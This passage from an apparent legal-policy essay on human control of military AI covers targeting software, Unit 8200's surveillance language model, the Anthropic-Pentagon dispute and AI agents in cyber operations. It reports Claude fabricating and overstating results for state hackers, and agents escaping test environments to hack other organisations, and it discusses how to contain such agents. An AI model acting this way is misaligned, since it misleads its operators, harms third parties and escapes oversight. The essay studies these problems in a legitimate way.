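These remedies focus on the person who receives the advice. They would work better with the controls described above on the age and source of information, since a sceptical officer with plenty of time can still approve a strike on a school if every available document lists it as a barracks. Slowing decisions also sacrifices some of the speed that armies buy the software for. Amoroso and colleagues accept this and want states to stop competing to fight at the speed of AI, which is a lot to ask of a government that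 expects its enemy to keep competing.

### Whether a decision at the strike is enough

Many military lawyers would reply that the rule should apply only at the strike. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues, about autonomous weapons, that the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons, not the technology itself. On this view, the main question is when commanders must take greater care. Software that finds targets would change nothing essential, because a commander who receives a doubtful report must check it or hold fire, whether it came from a scout or a computer.

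There are practical reasons to focus human control on the decision to strike rather than on intelligence collection. Most intelligence never leads to a strike, and the people who collect it often can't know what others will do with it. A separate rule for every sensor and database would spread responsibility over thousands of people, whereas the person who approves a strike is easy to identify. Limits on collection could also backfire, since an extra drone over Minab might have shown that there were children in the schoolyard.

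Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, supports part of this reply. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can make the same errors faster.

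The reply is right about where to place the duty, but requiring a person to decide is not enough, because an army could have an officer make the final decision and still lose much of the protection the officer was meant to provide. A person may well have made the final decision at Minab, which would be consistent with every account of what went wrong. The ICRC warns that integrating AI into targeting risks eroding the limits that humanitarian law already sets.

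A rule that applies when an officer decides whether to strike can work if it also requires that the officer know how old the evidence is and where it came from, have enough time to assess it, and have the power to order another check. Such a rule would apply the existing duty to verify, and it would not require a separate law on collecting intelligence that leads to strikes.

Investigators would also need to know whether the officer had these things. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose command records that log possible bias. A useful record for targeting software would include what was on the screen, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and how long the approval took. With such a record from 28 February, investigators could probably tell whether Maven brought back an old target, displayed a mistake someone else had made or gave a warning that people ignored.

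## Surveillance of whole populations by military AI

The duty to verify a target helps people whom an army is about to attack, but not the far larger number whose calls and movements it records without planning to strike them. These people lose their privacy, and some face arrest or blackmail because of what the records contain. Two recent cases concern such collection. Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly built a language model from Palestinians' phone calls, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to permit two uses of Claude, one of them mass surveillance of Americans.

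### The Unit 8200 language model

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence. It was training a large language model on millions of intercepted conversations, according to *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance. Speaking that many words at 150 a minute would take about 1,270 years, so people cannot have checked all of it.

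Three anonymous security sources confirmed that the project existed. Stronger evidence comes from a public lecture that an intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, gave in Tel Aviv in 2024. He introduced himself as the head of the project and said the team had tried to gather all the Arabic data that Israel had ever held. Existing models could handle formal written Arabic but not spoken dialects, and few transcripts of spoken Arabic are available online, so ordinary calls were valuable. One source gave the example of someone phoning to say they are waiting outside the school, which has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training.

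Officers would be able to ask the model questions about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it or how it would use it. They predict that it would increase arrests, based on what smaller models already do.

The army declined to answer specific questions, but said that any use of technological tools goes through a rigorous process led by professionals to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. This responds to a real worry about mistakes, since language models invent answers. But +972 Magazine's intelligence sources thought that in the West Bank the sheer number of arrests mattered more than the models' accuracy.

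### Arrest, detention and blackmail

The smaller models transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them. Two sources said the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another described a model that flags words suggesting "troublemaking". Commanders choose people to arrest from growing lists, and one source said a division commander sometimes simply wants 100 arrests a month. Several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a renewable six-month detention without charge or trial.

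A person makes each of these arrest decisions but may lack the knowledge to make them well. Software translates intercepted calls, so a commander who knows no Arabic can read them without help from the unit's language experts. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker after Facebook's automatic translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post first. Requiring an Arabic speaker to check the original before an arrest would catch errors like that one, but it would not help someone who really did curse the army on the phone to his brother.

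The allegations of blackmail predate the language model. More than a decade ago, soldiers who had served in Unit 8200 said they had monitored civilians with no militant connections to find material for blackmail, such as debts, a serious illness in the family or a person's sexual orientation. Armies can use such pressure to recruit informants. None of this testimony concerned AI, but a model that answers questions would make the work much faster. An officer could ask it which men in a village owe money and have a sick child, instead of relying on someone to listen to the calls.

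Later reporting, carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes a system that Unit 8200 has used since 2022 to store a huge archive of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The account draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped to prepare deadly airstrikes and had shaped operations in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft said its chief executive did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

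In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's terms had therefore restricted the unit's intelligence collection more visibly than any rule of war, although the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its archive off Microsoft's servers.

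### Occupation law and the right to privacy

The Hague Regulations let armies gather information about an enemy country with few restrictions. Occupation law is somewhat stricter, because the army controls the people it is collecting information about. Article 27 of Geneva Convention IV requires respect for their persons, honour and family rights. But it also allows measures of control and security "necessary as a result of the war", and the Hague Regulations oblige an occupier to maintain public order. An occupier can therefore lawfully investigate planned attacks, but neither treaty specifically deals with intercepting a whole population's calls.

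A court that applied Article 27 to the training data would have to decide whether using the call about the school was necessary. The army could argue that soldiers will go to the wrong houses if the software handles dialect poorly, so more data may mean fewer wrongful arrests. This is a fair point, but it would justify recording every conversation in the territory for as long as more data improved the model.

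The law is clearer about how an occupier may use the information it collects. Article 31 forbids coercion to obtain information, such as threatening to reveal a man's illness unless he informs on his neighbours. Article 78 allows an occupier to intern people only for imperative reasons of security, with a right of appeal and periodic review. A monthly quota of arrests is hard to reconcile with that test. Israel disputes that the Convention formally applies to the West Bank, though it says it observes the humanitarian provisions. The International Court of Justice rejected Israel's view of the Convention in a 2004 advisory opinion.

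Human rights law addresses surveillance more directly. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence. The International Court of Justice has said that the Covenant continues to apply in war, alongside humanitarian law, and that it covers what a state does when it exercises jurisdiction abroad, including in occupied territory. Israel and the United States maintain that the Covenant does not apply outside their own territory. Even under the court's interpretation, it is uncertain whether a state exercises jurisdiction over someone abroad merely by intercepting their calls.

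The most detailed standard comes from the European Court of Human Rights but binds neither country. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in May 2021, its Grand Chamber ruled on British bulk interception, which collected large quantities of international communications and searched them with "selectors" such as email addresses. The court did not prohibit bulk interception, but it held that the intrusion grows as the process moves from collection to searching to reading, and that safeguards must apply from beginning to end.

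The British system had three failings. A minister, rather than a body independent of the executive, authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not specify the categories of selectors. Staff could use selectors linked to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

Those safeguards show that a person in the loop contributes little on their own. An army might, for example, store every call in a city and require an officer to approve each search of the archive.

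| Stage | What the European court requires | What the officer's approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting and storing calls | Independent authorisation at the outset, on grounds set out in law | Nothing, because the calls are already in the archive |
| Searching | Categories of selectors in the warrant, and internal approval for those tied to a person | Internal approval, if the officer has to justify the search |
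| Reading | A need for each examination that is proportionate to the intrusion | Some protection, if the officer knows the purpose |
| Keeping and sharing | Time limits, rules on destruction, independent supervision | Nothing |
| Review | An independent body that can hear complaints and stop unlawful interception | Nothing |

The officer helps at two of the five stages. But however carefully he read each request, he could not provide the independence the court requires, because he belongs to the organisation that wants the information.

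The judgment concerned an intelligence service outside armed conflict, and European states can suspend part of the right to privacy in a war that threatens the life of the nation. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the majority had accepted far too much bulk surveillance. In 2023, however, the court held that people living abroad can rely on the right to privacy when Britain intercepts and searches their communications on British soil.

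Training a language model also fits the court's stages badly. Selectors are supposed to pick out a small part of what an agency intercepts, and the agency can delete the rest. Training uses everything, including calls that no selector would have matched. If the unit later deletes a recording, the model may still reproduce some of what was said in it.

### Anthropic's two limits

The American dispute concerned a contract, and court records document it unusually well. The parties agreed on most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous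 warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The dispute then came to a head within ten days:

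- On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
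- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him about revised contract wording and wrote "I think we are very close here".

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address, and that the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

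The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do. Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit.

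The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the government's case that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if it means no harm. This is a strong objection to having to call a company in the middle of a crisis. It is weaker against a fixed limit that a commander knows about in advance and can plan around, or avoid by buying another product.

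Parnell's answer also depends on what "mass surveillance" means. If the law already forbids it, a contract for all lawful uses forbids it too, and Anthropic's limit would not have restricted the Pentagon any further. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups disputed that premise in a court brief, saying that agencies already collect Americans' data in bulk lawfully, including by buying it (MLex, 2026). In 2018 the Supreme Court generally required a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from a phone company, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as covering data it buys. An agency might therefore be able to buy location data on several million Americans and have a model compile a profile of each one without breaking any law. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might rest on how each side defined its terms in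 practice.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among its "red lines" and said its deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes". To enforce its limits, OpenAI relies partly on supplying the model only through the cloud, where it runs software that checks for prohibited uses.

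This arrangement seems to give a supplier more ability to interfere than Anthropic had. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the California court found it undisputed that the company could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof of its claims, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about domestic surveillance misleading at best. In early March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment. According to the wording quoted by Townhall, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Altman added that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further change to the contract before using the system. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI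 adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash* reports that the ban also covers commercially bought personal data, which closes much of the gap the civil liberties groups had described.

Because of the word "intentionally", the amendment also would not obviously cover a case Amodei had warned about, a model that collects more than its user meant it to.

### Two rulings and an unfinished case

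Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism. She also found that the first law concerned adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, and noted that the Pentagon had vetted and praised Anthropic while both limits were in force. She cited news reports that the National Security Agency began using the company's newer model, Mythos, weeks after the designation. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

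The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

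Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deception, which would not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation under the second law stands in the meantime.

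### Limits on purpose and rules on control

Neither court had to decide whether using Claude for mass surveillance would be lawful. The dispute is still relevant to human control because Anthropic's two limits worked differently. A rule against fully autonomous weapons governs how an army carries out a task, so it may no longer apply if a person takes over the decision to strike, even if the missile and target are the same. The surveillance limit prohibited the task itself, no matter how many analysts the Pentagon assigned to supervise Claude.

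Amodei's argument for the limit on weapons depends on models being unreliable, so it weakens as they make fewer mistakes. His argument for the limit on surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can combine more scattered records about more people.

Rules on human control, such as those in the Geneva text, mostly resemble the weapons limit. Extended to surveillance, they would require people to approve searches, watch the system and switch it off when it goes wrong. If an agency holds the location records of three million people and an officer approves 400 searches a day, each for a good reason, the agency still knows where all three million slept last night, and a journalist's source still has reason to leave his phone at home. Whether the agency may hold those records depends on the grounds for collecting them, the scale of the collection and who authorised it,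 not on how diligently the officer reviews searches.

Limits on what surveillance may be used for also have weaknesses. They rely on unclear words like "mass" and "domestic", and the uses of an archive tend to change once it exists. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that whoever holds so much data can use it for any purpose they choose, and gave human rights activists and Palestinian construction as examples. A limit that nobody can check is also easy to ignore, as Anthropic's position shows. Checking it would require records of searches and an inspector with access to them, or technical checks of the kind OpenAI describes.

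Contracts are a poor way to set such limits. Each covers only one supplier's product, and a government that dislikes the terms can switch suppliers, as the Israeli and American cases suggest. Anthropic's limit also protected only Americans, so an American army occupying a foreign city might have complied with it while training a model on residents' calls. A statute or treaty could cover every supplier and protect foreigners too. But civil AI laws usually exclude defence, and governments that reject privacy duties abroad have little reason to accept new ones.

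Human control still matters where surveillance leads to a decision about one person. Before soldiers detain someone because of a call, a person who speaks the language could listen to the recording and write down why it justifies detention. The same check could apply before an intelligence officer approaches a possible informant. These decisions are far less frequent than searches, so people could make them with some care. An independent body would still have to decide whether the army may record the whole city.

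## AI agents in cyber espionage and cyber attack

Bulk interception collects what people send over a network, but an army has to break into their computers to read what they store there. An intruder who can copy a file can often also delete it or shut the machine down. Humanitarian law treats copying very differently from disabling, so it matters greatly whether a person decides when an AI agent may move from copying to disabling.

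### An espionage campaign run mostly by software

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored was using Claude to break into networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

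People did the rest of the work, which consisted mostly of decisions:

- which organisations to target;
- whether to go from examining a network to breaking into it;
- whether to use stolen passwords to reach further systems;
- which data to take and keep.

These decisions were quick. In one typical break-in, the software worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Extracting a database took two to six hours of the software's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's.

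A ten-minute review may be enough to decide whether a network is worth entering. But the operators were relying on summaries written by Claude, and Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. An officer who approved an operation from a similar summary might disable a civilian server that the software had labelled military.

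The operators were also deciding what was good for the operation, and had no particular reason to ask whether a break-in might stop a chemical plant from running safely. An army could ask that question at the same points, though. The campaign is evidence that people can keep the main decisions in an operation that software mostly carries out.

The percentages are rough because Anthropic inferred them from the volume and timing of requests. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so a similar group today would probably need fewer people and have less trouble with invented results.

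### What the US Army has asked for

Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, described documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. US Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, wants agents that can navigate computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets. A document for potential contractors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and explains that neutralising could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target".

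Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) includes more of The Intercept's findings. The agents would move from device to device until they found the target, send few reports back, conceal the ones they sent, and delete themselves afterwards. The Army could give them "predefined triggers" for what to attack and where, but it also wants them to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

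Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" on the public website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit that runs the ECHOTRIBBLE competition with the Army. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and five companies presented to an assessment team, which picked one on 8 October 2026. The contract was still to follow.

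Slides from June planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after work began. If the six months run from a contract signed after October, the prototype would be due in spring 2027 at the earliest. Pearl (2026) wrote in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* that it was unclear whether the Army had obtained any working hacking tool from the project. The documents are good evidence of what the Army wants, but they do not show that anyone can build it. The phrase "minimal human oversight" is also consistent with an officer approving every target before launch.

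The agents the command already uses do more modest work, such as searching the Pentagon's own network for intruders and playing the attacker in exercises, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in August 2026 that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the command had not let any agents take risks on their own. An earlier official roadmap, described in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, projected semi-autonomous agents by 2033, so ECHOTRIBBLE appears to be well ahead of that schedule.

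The American directive on autonomous weapons would not require senior officials to review these agents, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities. Humanitarian law would still apply to them in an armed conflict, but how strictly depends on whether their actions count as attacks.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

The usual starting point is the *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law by an international group of experts, first published in 2013. It defines a cyber operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Because this test concerns effects, an operation that opens a dam's gates and drowns a village is an attack even though the attacker only sent commands. The test also depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not only on what happened.

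Pure espionage falls below this threshold because copying a file leaves the file and the computer unchanged. The stolen information may later help someone plan an ambush, but only the ambush would count as an attack. Armies at war also face few legal restrictions on gathering information. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed seems unconnected to any armed conflict, and if so, humanitarian law did not apply to it. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, calls it the first documented autonomous cyber attack. Engineers commonly use "attack" this way, but the campaign was not an attack in the legal sense.

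The Manual records disagreement among its experts over whether an operation causes damage if it stops a computer from working without breaking it. Most would count loss of function as damage if repair requires replacing physical parts. Some would also count it if repair requires reinstalling the operating system.

Governments have since disagreed about whether loss of function alone counts as an attack, and the CCDCOE collection quotes their positions. France treats a temporary outage as an attack if the other side has to act to restore the service, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. Costa Rica includes fully reversible outages. Israel does not count loss of function alone, though it would count cutting the power at a military airfield if a plane is likely to crash as a result.

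Ireland objects that, under the narrow reading, someone could shut down a civilian electricity, banking or communications network without triggering the rules that protect civilians. Israel argues mainly from history that economic sanctions and the seizure of property can also do great harm but have never counted as attacks. Ireland's reading fits the rule's purpose better. Israel reasonably describes how lawyers used the word "attack" in the past, but a bank whose records and payments all run on computers is much easier to shut down from abroad than banks were when diplomats drafted the rule in the 1970s.

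Deleting data raises a separate difficulty because the law protects civilian "objects", and most of the Manual's experts thought that data is not an object, since nobody can see or touch it. On that view, erasing data is an attack only if a system stops working or someone gets hurt as a result. Critics answer that data can be altered and destroyed much as a building can, and that this matters more than whether it is tangible. Under the expansive interpretation that Biggio and Kastelic describe, the law protects essential civilian data as an object. If an agent erased a country's pension records but left the pension office's computers running, a government that takes the narrow view could deny that it had attacked anything, even though hundreds of thousands of people would go without their money.

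Many governments have not decided on the legal status of civilian data. Brazil says the question deserves further reflection, and Switzerland calls it a challenge. The United States has said that even a cyber operation that does not amount to an attack must be "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war" if it destroys enemy property. This would limit the deletion of data if data counts as property, which is also uncertain.

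In the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, "neutralize" includes both temporary disabling and deletion, so both of these disputes apply to it. An officer who orders an agent to "neutralize" a server has therefore not yet decided whether to carry out an attack.

### One agent, three outcomes

Suppose two countries are at war. An officer sends an AI agent into the network of a haulage company that carries ammunition for the enemy's army and medicine for clinics. The officer instructs the agent to neutralise the ammunition deliveries.

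In the mildest outcome, the agent copies the delivery schedule and leaves. This is espionage, and it would not be an attack under any of the state positions mentioned above. The duties to verify the target and weigh civilian harm therefore do not apply, although the officer must still take constant care to spare civilians. The officer could lawfully have launched the agent without knowing about the medicine.

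Anthropic found evidence that the operators of the 2025 campaign passed their access on to other teams. If another unit later uses the officer's access to shut the company down, the legal category changes, and that unit may know only what the agent wrote about the network. Someone should have to make a new decision before the second unit acts.

Now suppose the agent disables the company's main server and all deliveries stop. The server is probably a lawful target because it helps to supply the enemy's army. In France's view, this is an attack if the company has to repair or reinstall something. If so, the officer should have considered the clinics and decided whether the expected deaths and injuries were excessive.

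On the narrow reading, an operation is an attack only if it could be expected to cause physical harm. The officer then has to find out what happens to the clinics' patients to know whether the law requires finding out. This is awkward for an officer who plans one operation over several weeks, and it hardly works for an agent that chooses whether to copy, delete or disable after it has entered a system. A simple rule would be safer: treat every operation that disables something as an attack when deciding who must approve it.

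Deletion is harder to classify because its effect depends on whether the company has a backup, which the officer probably cannot know in advance. If the agent erases the schedule and there is a backup, the lorries may leave an hour late. Without one, deliveries may stop for a week, much as if the agent had disabled the server.

In the worst outcome, the agent copies itself from the company's system to a hospital that orders supplies through it, and disables the hospital's computers. Something similar happened in 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian companies to businesses around the world and disrupted American hospitals. Western governments attribute NotPetya to Russian military intelligence.

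If patients were likely to die, the operation is an attack under every interpretation of the term. The Geneva Conventions also give hospitals special protection, whether or not an operation counts as an attack. The officer would argue that nobody could have expected the agent to go there. That defence became weaker in 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. According to The Intercept, nobody had told those agents to attack anything. In one incident, mentioned by DefenseScoop, an OpenAI model attacked the company Hugging Face.

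Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I also forbids attacks by means whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires. An agent that copies itself without limit might therefore be unlawful to use even against the ammunition schedule. Attackers must suspend an attack once they learn that it is unlawful, but an officer whose agent seldom reports back might not learn about the hospital in time to do so.

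The enemy would see only that a hospital had lost its computers. Yang notes that when AI escalates an operation by itself, it is hard to determine under existing legal doctrine whether this was a deliberate act of the state or a technical anomaly. Responsibility seems to me easier to establish, since the state's own forces launched the agent. But the enemy may retaliate before anyone has explained that the attack on the hospital was a mistake, and may not believe the explanation.

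### Whether machine speed rules out approval

Officers who work on cyber defence object that human approval is too slow. Eubank called supervising agents a "delicate dance" because they move so much faster than people. In an Army exercise described by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, officials asked 14 companies how to respond if an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. One project that followed would automate the response, at first with a human operator and perhaps later without one. Breaking Defense reports that Eubank's command is still working out how much risk to accept from agents, and suggests that some threats may be too fast for people to make every high-stakes decision.

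The objection is clearly right about individual steps. At the peak of the 2025 campaign, Claude carried out several operations a second. Even at two a second, an hour's work would need 7,200 approvals. An officer who spent five seconds on each would take ten hours and would not read the requests properly.

It is much less convincing when applied to approving whole stages of work, because the campaign's operators did this and still ran a fast operation. Anthropic gives times for two of the reviews. Even if all 30 targets had reached both, and each review had taken the maximum time, a person would have spent 15 hours on them in total. An army could spend several times that, and use the extra time to ask who else depends on each system.

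Speed also matters more in defence than in offence. When an agent finds an intruder on one of the Army's laptops, waiting ten minutes for permission to disconnect the laptop could let the intruder reach a hundred others. Disconnecting it is easy to reverse and mostly affects the Army, so a commander can sensibly authorise it in advance. Striking back at the computer the intrusion came from is riskier. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, told The Intercept that an enemy might be operating from inside an American water utility, and asked whether an agent would "take that down too".

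ECHOTRIBBLE is mainly meant for offence, where the attacker usually chooses when to begin, so a planned operation against a haulage company can normally wait for an officer to check the target. Waiting can lose the opportunity in some cases, such as when the enemy notices the agent or is about to repair the weakness it used. That loss may be large, but a commander who holds fire because a target is doubtful accepts the same kind of loss.

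A harder problem is that the officer may be unable to reach the agent. The Army wants its agents to work on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to other networks, and to stay hidden. An agent on an air-gapped system cannot request approval, and if an agent does have a connection, sending a request may reveal it. An order to stop may also fail to reach the agent. A faster approval process would not solve these problems.

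### Limits that work without a connection

Yang suggests limits on the time, area and payload of autonomous weapons, and a communication link that lets a person override the system. The link may be missing in a cyber operation, but the other limits have fairly direct counterparts. An agent can have an expiry date, a list of networks and devices it may enter, a list of actions it may take there, and a maximum number of copies. The list of networks has to cover the route as well as the target, or an agent on its way to an enemy server could damage a water utility without breaking any of its limits.

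Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, shows both the value and the weakness of built-in limits. It had an end date and checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before doing damage. It still spread to computers in many countries, but the only established physical damage was in Iran. Its programmers had fixed its behaviour in advance, whereas an agent built on a language model works out its own steps and may not stay within certain networks even when instructed to.

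The limits therefore need separate software that checks every action and blocks any that is not on the list. William Marcellino, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in the Bot Mutiny summary that current public AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. If he is right, the checking software should refuse anything unexpected rather than leave it to the agent's judgement. Containing an agent would still be difficult. The companies whose agents escaped had designed the test environments themselves, whereas an army's agent would be inside the enemy's network, on computers the army does not manage. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the Army's own cyber institute, describe a "control deficit" because the technical safeguards, trust and governance needed for such agents are underdeveloped.

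An operator can stop an agent by sending a signal if there is a connection. Without one, the agent can be built to stop itself at a fixed time, or as soon as a regular renewal of its permission fails to arrive. Renewals are safer but would make long missions on air-gapped systems impossible, so the Army would probably choose the fixed time. An agent that deletes itself may also erase the evidence of what it did. The Army should at least keep an identical copy, with the original instructions and limits, for investigators to test how it behaves.

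Whoever authorises an operation would set the agent's list of permitted actions in advance. One approval could cover reading and copying throughout a named military network. Disabling a system or deleting its data should need separate approval from someone who has checked what else depends on that system, whether or not their government regards deletion as an attack. If the agent is connected to its operators, it can report what it has found and wait for that approval, as Claude did in the espionage campaign.

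Commanders would rightly object that a list written in advance would cost them some missions, because they want autonomous agents precisely for networks they do not know, where the list may leave out the best route or the real target. They could recover some of those missions by first sending an agent that may only look and copy, then authorising another to disable what the first one found. On an air-gapped system, the first agent might have to bring its findings back out before anyone could approve the second step. If it cannot do that, and nobody knows whether a hospital relies on the same server, the officer has no basis for letting it do more than copy.

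## Blinding lasers and other weapons meant not to kill

No treaty specifies when a hacking agent may disable a system, but states have agreed a rule on the use of one weapon that does not kill, the blinding laser. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), adopted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), applies whether a person or a machine aims the laser, so it is not a rule on human control. But it is the best precedent for a treaty rule on a non-lethal system.

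### What the protocol bans and permits

Article 1 forbids the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their functions in combat. The ban covers the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone else, but they may make them. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports that ten states wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate.

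Soldiers may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, and the ban does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect. But Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when using any laser system. Dazzlers, which blind temporarily, remain lawful, and so do lasers meant to kill. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the distinction between blinding and killing lasers "morally bizarre", but explains it by how little armies had to give up.

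The protocol's weakest part is its exemption for lasers used against optical equipment. A laser aimed at a tank's camera damages the camera, but one aimed at binoculars passes through them and burns the user's retina. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, argues that the exemption does not cover this because the blinding would be direct and deliberate.

### Why states acted early

Sweden and Switzerland first raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, when most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts to collect medical and technical evidence. Opponents of restrictions said it was better to be blinded than killed. Many officials also accepted limits on harm to civilians but not on harm to soldiers in combat, and a laser that blinds one soldier at a time is neither indiscriminate nor lethal.

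In January 1995 the American delegation still opposed a ban. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the American delegate Michael Matheson, who said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". Two products changed the debate that year. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser for injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers, and the US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Campaigners publicised the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon, which on 1 September renounced lasers designed to blind. The conference adopted the protocol six weeks later.

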